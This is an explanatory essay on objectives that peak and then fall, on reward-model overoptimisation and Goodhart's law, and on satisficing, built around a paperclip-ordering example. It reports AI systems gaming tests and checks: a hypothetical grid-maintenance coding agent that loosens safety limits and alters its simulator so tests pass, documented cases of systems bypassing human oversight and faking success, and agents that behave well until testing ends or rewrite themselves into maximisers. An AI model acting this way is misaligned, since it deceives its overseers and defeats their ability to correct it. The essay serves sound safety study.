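# Learning Objectives Where Too Much of a Good Thing Becomes Catastrophic

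## Objectives that rise, peak and fall

A nonmonotonic objective is one whose value rises with the amount of something and then falls. Salt in soup and the dose of many medicines are familiar examples. Psychologists call this pattern the inverted U. *Too Much Of A Good Thing* (Grant and Schwartz, 2011) traces the evidence for it across psychology and connects it to Aristotle's advice to cultivate virtues at a level between deficiency and excess. The paper also criticizes research on positive traits for concentrating on their benefits, which hid how often those traits do harm at high levels.

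The pattern matters in artificial intelligence because designers usually give a learning system a number to maximize. If that number keeps growing with something that is only good up to a point, a more capable system will do more damage than a weak one. A designer can tell the system to accept a good enough result, limit how hard it searches, write the turning point into the objective, or try to estimate where that point is. These approaches all need the same few terms, which the example of an office that has run out of paperclips can introduce.

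### Three shapes

The first few clips are useful because there are loose papers on every desk. If five clips cover the need, the shape of the objective determines how the office's total benefit changes with each extra clip.

Under saturation, extra clips sit in a drawer and add nothing to the total. Under a threshold, they also add nothing until the sixteenth falls into the only printer and wrecks it, a loss of 325. Under an inverted U, every clip after the fifth uses money and space worth more than it brings in, so the total falls from the sixth clip on.

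| Clips | Saturation | Threshold | Inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 15 | 25 | 25 | −75 |
| 20 | 25 | −300 | −200 |

The columns are identical up to five clips, so an office that has never owned more than five cannot tell which one describes it. Trying ten would reveal an inverted U but would not distinguish saturation from the cliff. In *How much compensation is too much?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2017) addressed a similar uncertainty about refunds larger than the purchase price. Nobody knew whether a very large refund merely stopped adding to customers' loyalty or actually reduced it. They predicted an inverted U, and their results agreed. A shop that refunds too much may therefore lose customers as well as money.

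### Peak, harm limit and catastrophe threshold

The inverted U in the table comes from the formula

$$V(x) = 10x - x^2$$

where $x$ is the number of clips. Each clip brings 10 units of benefit, and the cost of holding them grows with the square of their number. The idea of an office worker whose ideal is five paperclips comes from Henry and colleagues (2025), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, though their own model is more elaborate than this quadratic.

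The peak is the amount at which value is highest, here five clips with a value of 25. The harm limit is the amount beyond the peak at which total value falls back to zero. Here that is ten clips, which leave the office as well off as with none. At twenty clips the value is −200.

The peak and the harm limit are easy to confuse, because something reaches zero at each of them. At the peak it is marginal value, the value that a little more would add. The derivative of the formula gives it:

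$$V'(x) = 10 - 2x$$

The marginal value, $10 - 2x$, is zero at five clips and −10 at ten. In whole clips, the fifth adds 1 and the sixth takes 1 away. The total value and the average value per clip, $10 - x$, both reach zero at ten. An agent that stops when another clip would add nothing therefore stops at five with 25 units, while one that continues until the total falls to zero stops at ten and loses all 25.

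Henry and colleagues call the peak the "hormetic apex" and the harm limit the "hormetic limit", after hormesis, the dose-response pattern in which low doses help and high doses harm. In their analysis of production rates, they mistakenly treat the limit as the point where marginal utility is zero, but total utility is zero there. In their analysis of a single batch, they correctly place the apex at five clips and the limit at about twelve, where marginal utility is already negative.

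Knowing where an objective peaks is not enough to locate its harm limit, because the ratio between the two depends on the formula. The harm limit is always twice the peak in the quadratic, about 2.4 times the peak in the batch model, and about 1.7 times the peak in the rate model, which peaks at 0.015 clips per minute and has a limit of 0.025.

The third point is the catastrophe threshold, the amount beyond which the loss is intolerable or cannot be undone. The curve alone does not determine it. If the office can absorb a loss of at most 200, the threshold is twenty clips, the positive solution of $10x - x^2 = -200$. If it could absorb a loss of 600, the threshold would be thirty, but the peak and the harm limit would stay the same. In the broken-printer version, the harm limit and the catastrophe threshold fall on the same clip, so there is no stretch of mild harm beforehand to serve as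 a warning.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) similarly defines catastrophe as value below a safety threshold. The threshold is no higher than the value the designer could expect from an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or the designer's wishes, which is roughly the value before anyone deploys the system. For the office that baseline is zero, so under this definition too, a catastrophe can begin only at or beyond the harm limit.

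*Single-peaked functions and the theory of preference* (Coombs and Avrunin, 1977) derives single peaks from more basic good and bad components of an option. It shows that a single peak is inevitable with one component and quite likely with two, but has to be contrived with three or more. The office example has two components, usefulness and cost. An objective with many components may well have several peaks, and then "the peak" needs a more careful definition than it gets in this example.

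### Agents and what they maximise

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. In the standard picture, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out before criticising it, the agent sends an action to its environment, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, and it may involve chance. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. An expected-utility maximiser weights the utility $u(o)$ of each possible outcome by its probability under a policy, adds up the results, and picks the policy with the highest sum:

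$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid \pi)\, u(o)$$

Here $\rho(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$.

Suppose one supplier always delivers five clips, and another delivers either none or ten with equal probability. Both deliver five on average, but with $V$ as the utility, the reliable supplier has an expected utility of 25 and the erratic one has an expected utility of 0. For this formula, expected utility equals the utility of the average delivery minus the variance, so more variable deliveries are worse even when the average is the same.

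An agent that maximises $V$ is harmless. It orders five clips from the reliable supplier and stops, because $V$ includes the peak. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined the opposite, now known as the paperclip maximiser. This is a superintelligence, far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

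The two machines have different objectives. The true reward is what the designer cares about, here $V$, and in real cases nobody can usually measure it directly. The proxy reward is a measurable substitute that the agent optimises, such as a count of clips. A reward model is a proxy reward learned from human judgements. People choose between pairs of outcomes, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the designer derives a score from its predictions. Developers commonly train language models to increase such scores.

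### How hard an agent selects

Selection starts from a base distribution, which is a trusted or ordinary distribution of actions. For a language model, this is usually the distribution of the model's own answers before this round of optimisation. For the office, it could be the record of past orders. Suppose 60% of those orders were for two clips, 39.9% were for five, and 0.1% were for twenty because of typing errors.

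Optimisation strength is how hard a procedure selects for high proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a program draws $n$ candidates from the base distribution, scores each with the proxy and keeps the top scorer. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution $P$ and a base distribution $Q$,

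$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The fraction is how many times more likely an action has become, and the sum averages the logarithm of that fraction over actions drawn from the new distribution. The result is zero if the distribution hasn't changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

If the office now draws $n$ orders from its record and keeps the one with the most clips, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

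| $n$ | Average clips (proxy reward) | Chance of a 20-clip order | Expected value (true reward) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.1% | 19.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 0.6% | 23.2 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 9.5% | 3.6 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 63.2% | −117.3 | 4.05 |

The proxy reward increases with every row of the table, while the true reward increases until $n = 6$ and then collapses. At $n = 100$ the average order of 6.4 clips still looks harmless, since delivering that number every time would be worth about 23. The damage comes from the one order in ten that is for twenty clips. That order is a typing error that hardly mattered in ordinary business, but it becomes the most likely order when selection is strong enough.

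KL divergence is a convenient measure of how much optimisation a single method has done, but a poor way to compare methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy step by step towards higher reward, uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for comparable optimisation. They also point out that a tiny, well-targeted change to the policy can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

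### Two reasons for the fall

In both tables, value rises and then falls, but in the first it changes with the amount of something and in the second with optimisation strength. Writers often treat these patterns as the same, although they can have entirely different causes.

Some things are good in moderate amounts but harmful in larger ones. For example, Henry and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 12 observational studies in which the risk of depression was lower for people who drank up to 600 mL of coffee a day and higher for people who drank more. Observational data cannot show that coffee caused these differences. If it did, measuring coffee more accurately would not remove the turning point. An agent that buys coffee for someone needs an objective that rises to a peak and then falls.

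In other cases more of the good is always better, and the trouble lies in the proxy. Gao and colleagues built such a case on purpose. They let one large reward model play the part of human judges, so that its score was the true reward and a higher score was better by construction. They then trained other reward models on its verdicts and selected a language model's answers with those. As selection grew stronger, the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ the curve fitted

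$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Set $\alpha$ to 10 and $\beta$ to 1 and this is the paperclip formula again, with a peak at $\alpha/2\beta$ and a return to the starting level at $\alpha/\beta$. The resemblance is only in the algebra. None of the answers suffered from too much quality; the selection had moved towards answers that the proxy overrated. If the program could select on the true reward directly, as Khalaf and colleagues note, the true reward would simply keep rising.

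This second kind of fall is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. It is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An imperfect proxy does not always cause overoptimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so selecting harder does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues list four courses the true reward can take as optimisation grows stronger: it can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start.

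The two causes can also work together, as in the office table, where clips become harmful in large numbers and the clip count has no peak. A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) may be a real case. Over three early checkpoints, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.440 and then 0.333. On a larger held-out set of 320 questions, its accuracy was 0.43 lower after training than before. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

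A legal answer needs some length and some citations, but too much of either buries the point, so this is plausibly a case of a good thing becoming harmful in excess. The proxy also kept rising as accuracy fell. The figures do not establish that the padding caused the errors, which matters to a designer because the remedies differ. A penalty on excess length would stop the padding, but the model could still exploit other flaws in the proxy. A proxy that tracked accuracy better would deal with the errors, but it could still allow answers much longer than is useful to readers.

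## Why optimising an imperfect measure can end in catastrophe

When selection on a proxy becomes too strong, the true reward falls. It may fall only to where it started, in which case the designer has wasted some effort, or it may fall below that point, in which case everyone would have been better off leaving the system switched off. The outcome depends on the kind of error in the proxy and on what the agent gives up to raise its score.

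### Four ways a measure breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, because a high score is probably due partly to luck. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An option that scores 3 then has an average true reward of 1.5, and one that scores 4 has an average of 2. The true reward is on average only half the score, but the designer still does better by picking the higher score. Knowing how the noise is distributed can help recover some of the loss. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a proxy that equals the true reward plus or minus 10, with even odds, where the true reward has a variance of only 1. A score of 11.2 almost certainly means a true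 reward of 1.2, while a score of −8.7 means 1.3, so the option with the much lower score is better.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to change one thing by acting on another that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. For example, people carry umbrellas when rain is likely, but carrying one won't make it rain. Gao and colleagues describe a version for reward models, in which informative answers tend to be longer, so the model learns to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Acting on a sound relationship can also destroy it. For example, putting enough windmills in one windy spot will slow the wind there.

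In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high values of a measure leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read accurately in ordinary weather but too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking storm damage when the damage is worst. The office's twenty-clip order was a failure of this kind, because more clips were better among the ordinary orders of two and five, but the pattern did not hold at twenty.

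Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with its own goals. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four failures appear roughly in this order as optimisation grows stronger. Regressional error appears with the first selection. Causal failure comes next, although it depends more on intervening than on selecting hard, since the umbrella fails on the first attempt. Extremal failure needs enough selection to leave the range in which the designer checked the proxy, and it often gives no warning. Adversarial failure comes last because it takes a capable strategist, who also has a reason to behave well until testing is over. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their curves might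 no longer hold once models could use such strategies. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way* that language models can now manipulate labelling systems to look better.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises this grouping, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be useful and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Goodhart was writing about statistical regularities that collapse when a government tries to use them for control. In the normal example above, the regularity holds and stronger selection always helps, but this is no longer true if the errors can be large enough.

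### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre, where the rare extreme values lie. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, and light otherwise. The normal distribution has light tails, while a power law has a heavy one, with the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinking like $1/x^3$, for example.

Let the proxy reward be $U = V + X$, where the true reward $V$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X$ is an independent error. Suppose a designer keeps only the options whose proxy reward reaches some minimum. The table gives the average true reward of those options when the error is normal with the same variance and when it follows the power law.

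| Minimum proxy reward | True reward, normal error | True reward, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.015 |

With normal errors, a score of 20 most likely comes from a true reward and an error of about 10 each, so a high score is good evidence of a high true reward. With power-law errors, an error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 draws, whereas a true reward above 10 practically never occurs. Nearly every option that scores 20 therefore has an ordinary true reward and a very large error. As selection gets stricter, the true reward first rises and then falls back to its starting value of zero.

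Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both columns. Their main interest was a common safeguard in the training of language models, which is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi_0$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. If the error is light-tailed and independent of a light-tailed true reward with no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true reward of the best policy without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with a proxy reward as high as anyone likes, a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes, and a true reward no better than the base policy's.

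The second result is counterintuitive, but it can be explained by calculating how much KL divergence a rare, enormous error adds. Suppose a policy copies the base policy almost always but, with a small probability $p$, gives an answer whose error is at least $t$. This adds roughly $pt$ or more to the average proxy reward and about $p \log(p/q)$ to the KL divergence, where $q$ is the probability that the base policy makes such an error.

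| Size of error, $t$ | Probability, $p$ | Gain in proxy reward | KL cost, power-law error | KL cost, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.003 | 50 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 0.000005 | 5 trillion |

Under the power law, the proxy reward rises a hundredfold while the penalty falls almost to zero. The true reward stays at the base level because the answers with huge errors are otherwise ordinary. Under the normal distribution, the same approach incurs a prohibitively large penalty.

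This proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a simple penalty, the reward and the KL divergence will more likely grow together, and the true reward may grow too. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL, under which a policy can adjust the quality of its answers and how often and how severely it exploits the proxy. Once the exploits supply most of the proxy reward, the policy gains more by giving up quality than by exploiting less often.

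The "catastrophe" in their title is a return to the base level, which on its own is disappointing rather than catastrophic. The true reward can fall below that level only if it is related to the error in some way. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) gives an example. The true reward, which the paper calls the goal, can't go below zero and averages 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when the goal is smallest. In one version of their formula, the options that score above 100 have an average goal of about 1/10,000. Further selection pushes the goal towards zero, its worst possible value. A somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because a large error then indicates a small goal even more reliably. The earlier *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) assumed that the error was independent of the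 goal. It found that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower goals among the top scorers.

Light tails aren't a guarantee either. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy whose error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero outside that band. Keeping only options with a proxy score of at least 1 gives an average true reward of about 0.74, but raising the minimum to 4 cuts it to about 0.32, because nearly all the high scorers are now mediocre options with large positive errors. The paper says the average true reward approaches 0 as the minimum keeps rising. It actually approaches 1, the top of the noisy band, but in either case the true reward stops growing while the proxy reward continues to rise.

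Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models from that period, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that one test of Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence but only about 0.02 to the average reward, so it did not provide the low-divergence exploit in the table. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the result may not carry over to newer or larger reward models.

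If error is light-tailed and independent, strong selection should be safe, yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error was not independent, because whatever makes the proxy overrate an answer may also be something people dislike. They could not rule out heavier tails in the reward models that Gao's team used.

### What an objective leaves out

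Limited resources can create this dependence. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, so none becomes harmful in excess. But the attributes compete for resources, so the agent can increase the ones in its objective by reducing the others.

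Their example is a site that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being.

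| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trade is good at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce. Later the agent gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for small gains, and the site ends up worse off than when it started.

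Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such an optimisation converges, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were not, the agent could lower it further and spend the freed resources on something in the proxy. The harm then depends on how low the minimum is. In the table it is zero, and the loss is small. Their second theorem covers attributes with much lower minimums. If going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum, the true reward eventually falls below any chosen level. This holds for every incomplete choice of attributes and every optimisation algorithm. Diminishing returns, which are common in real life, are enough to meet the first condition under some mild assumptions.

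### How much a safe objective would have to specify

A natural response is to put more into the objective. Marklund and colleagues ask how many more bits of information a designer would need to put in. In their model, an outcome is an entire sequence of future observations, and its true reward lies between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward, and the agent, which knows its environment, chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

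Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two values. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the baseline mentioned earlier, the best expected true reward from an uninformed policy. A robot with a randomly initialised neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, $\overline{V}$, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows its environment but optimises a reward function chosen with no information about that environment or the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would do everything in its power to rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. In the cases they are concerned with, $\overline{V}$ is therefore close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They speak of catastrophe below a safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, which can be any level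 from $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2$ up to $V_0$, where $\overline{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the random goal produces.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as its human managers run it now. An agent that acts at random is unlikely to do much damage, since even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. A highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. There would be fewer outages, but a higher risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer can forbid this trick once someone has thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

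The main theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy $\hat{r}$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and $\sup$ picks out the most attainable outcome. $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The theorem assumes that the proxy carries no information about the environment beyond what the true reward carries, that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.

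The divergence is roughly the number of bits it takes to specify one safe outcome. The fraction in front accounts for the possibility that the agent may be unable to bring that outcome about. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, an agent going through a list of them will need to check about a billion before it finds one it can bring about.

If the safety threshold is 0.5 and $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2$ is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot but quite feasible. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the coding agent by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. For the formula to give one terabyte per outcome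 at the same threshold, $\overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2$ would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. This is less absurd than it looks if an outcome is a raw string of terabytes, nearly all of which are noise. But it means that the size of the bound depends almost entirely on how rare good outcomes are among all conceivable ones.

The risk of catastrophe also depends on how well the agent can generalise. If rewards are independent, learning that one outcome is terrible tells the agent nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of their result, in which outcomes fall into known groups that share a reward. This version depends on the attainability of a whole group rather than a single outcome. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes may be either all attainable or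 all unattainable.

This step is open to doubt. If a group contains a billion outcomes, each attainable independently with a chance of one in a billion, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound in the example above drops from 4 billion bits to about 6. Real groups will fall somewhere between these extremes. A group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" contains a great many different futures, and a capable agent could probably reach one of them in most environments. The theorem is much less alarming if people's values divide the future into broad groups like this and the agent learns where the boundaries are.

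Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best uninformed policies and let the agent optimise the proxy, with a KL penalty for moving away from those policies. As long as some of these policies might turn out better than others in the real environment, there is a proxy and a strength of optimisation for which the expected true reward exceeds $V_0$, however few bits the designer supplies. The right cap on capability can therefore leave people better off than they were without the agent, as well as prevent disaster. The theorem doesn't specify the cap or the size of the gain, and it may not hold for the designer's proxy. Quantilizers and stopping rules are practical attempts to find such a cap.

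### How far the premises hold

All these results assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can revise it. On the recommendation site, the person can put the scarcest attributes into the proxy, let the agent improve them a little, and then reassess. The person should start with revenue and engagement, and stop when all four attributes reach 5. This approach is guaranteed to work only if the agent wastes no resources, works slowly enough for the person to react, and does not obstruct the revisions. If the agent could destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain, the only safe move is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an agent does no harm by improving some attributes if it keeps every omitted one constant. However, it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has written down.

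An agent that learns from people as it acts may need fewer bits from its designer at the outset. Marklund and colleagues list three ways to do this: the designer can comment on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can pick up clues from its surroundings. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. Current practice may already depart somewhat from their assumptions. When people compare answers that a model actually produced, they are judging attainable outcomes, so the agent may learn something about its environment from these comparisons, as well as about what people want.

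The theorem also applies only to objectives that score outcomes, not to those that score actions directly, such as a reward for imitating what a person would do. Restricting an agent to objectives of the second kind would give up much of the appeal of very capable AI, which is that someone could reward it for curing cancer without knowing how to do it.

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues concerns a near-perfect optimiser, whereas developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, but it might still behave as though it were, and Marklund and colleagues describe its safety as an open question. In their theorem the danger grows with competence, so evidence that today's systems are safe doesn't show that a much more capable system would be safe with the same objective.

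The most direct reply is that objectives learned from people are less brittle than those in the models. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, were benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective afterwards. They cite Belrose and Pope's 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* as an example of disagreement about the wider risk. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured also give the reply some support, since a learned reward with extreme errors would have been much easier to exploit. And if a reward model generalised as people do, the assumption of independent rewards, on which the bound depends heavily, would not hold.

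AI systems still exploit flaws in their objectives, even when those objectives are learned. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. They looked for behaviour that turned up during other work and mostly left out staged tests of deception and coercion. Their cases include systems that bypassed human oversight in physical manipulation tasks and one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to fake success. They conclude that models trained on internet-scale data still exploit flawed objectives and can even do so more effectively. Because they chose the cases for being surprising, the collection can't show how often such behaviour occurs or how much harm it would do in more capable systems.

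## Satisficing and mild optimisation

One way to stop an agent from optimising too hard is to let it settle for a result that is good enough. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who was describing how people choose. Economic theory assumed that people know every option, can rank every outcome and work out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that anyone makes these calculations in complex situations, and described a simpler procedure. A person sets an aspiration level, the lowest result they would find satisfactory, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. A year later Simon called this satisficing.

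Simon's main example is a house sale. A seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer that reaches it. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. In an appendix, Simon shows that the seller should hold out for the average price they can expect from waiting. Suppose each day's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The seller should then hold out for $15,000 on the second-to-last day and $16,250 on the day before that. This calculation requires the distribution of all future offers, which real sellers rarely know, so they start high and adjust as offers come in.

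The procedure saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of two examples.

Simon's aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, settling where very few options qualify. That suits a person with limited abilities, but it would be dangerous in a capable machine with a flawed proxy. The level would keep rising as long as the machine reached it easily, until only extreme options were good enough. To be safe, a satisficer needs an aspiration level that doesn't rise with its abilities.

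### Good enough for the office

Suppose an agent buys paperclips for the office and accepts any order with a true value of at least 20:

$$10x - x^2 \ge 20 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 5 - \sqrt{5} \,\le\, x \,\le\, 5 + \sqrt{5}$$

The acceptable range runs from 2.76 to 7.24, or from 3 to 7 whole clips. The worst of these whole-clip orders is worth 21, and the best is worth 25. Maximising the true value would be just as safe, so satisficing only shortens the agent's search.

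In practice the agent has only a proxy, such as "at least 3 clips". This proxy sets no upper limit, so orders for three clips and for three million both pass, even though the larger order would lose the office about 9 trillion units of value.

The outcome then depends on where the agent looks first. If it draws orders at random from the office's past records until one contains at least three clips, it gets five clips 99.75% of the time and the mistaken order for twenty 0.25% of the time. The expected true value is 24.4, which is better than best-of-$n$ sampling from the same records achieves at any $n$. If it starts with the largest order any supplier will accept, it accepts that order immediately, and the result is disastrous. Quantilizers, which draw at random from the highest-scoring part of a base distribution, make this dependence on the starting point explicit.

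### Three designs with one name

"Satisficing" refers to at least three designs, and an objection to one may not apply to another. A stopping rule, like Simon's, accepts the first option that reaches a set threshold. A capped utility function gives no credit beyond the threshold, but the agent still maximises the capped function's expected value. A constrained maximiser keeps some quantities above set minimums while making another as large as possible.

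The constrained design also has roots in Simon's paper, which covers choices with several kinds of pay-off. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige but have no common scale for them. They can still set a minimum for each. Simon's job seeker accepts any job that meets all the minimums, whereas a constrained maximiser would look for the highest salary among those jobs.

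When outcomes are uncertain, it also matters whether the designer applies the level before or after averaging. Consider two rules for the office:

$$\text{accept if } \mathbb{E}[\text{clips}] \ge 3 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[\min(\text{clips},\, 3)]$$

A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of producing three million clips, and otherwise none, produces three clips on average. The rule on the left accepts it, although its expected true value is about −9 million. The rule on the right counts three million clips as three, so it gives the gamble a score of 0.000003 and ranks it below three certain clips. Capping each outcome therefore stops the agent from favouring long shots, but the agent still maximises the expected capped score.

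### Turning into a maximiser

Satisficers look safer than maximisers because they don't need to get as much utility as possible. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this advantage disappears if the agent can rewrite itself. The four-step argument concerns an agent that accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches a set level.

1. A maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, because it never makes a worse decision by that measure.
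2. If a satisficer has a plan that reaches its level, it could also reach the level by becoming a maximiser and leaving the rest to its new self.
3. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier route.
4. Unless designers block this route very carefully, they should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers.

The first step holds unless other agents punish maximisers, an exception Armstrong allows for. The second step follows from the first, but it shows only that the satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable. An agent that already has an acceptable plan can simply carry it out. The "want" in the title depends on the third step, which assumes that the agent looks for the easiest route first and finds self-modification easy. The definition of a satisficer includes neither assumption.

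A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its target. Sally, who needs an expected 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she receives 8 clips or goes through to a final round, where the host offers her 9 clips and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected winnings would be (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expected winnings would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

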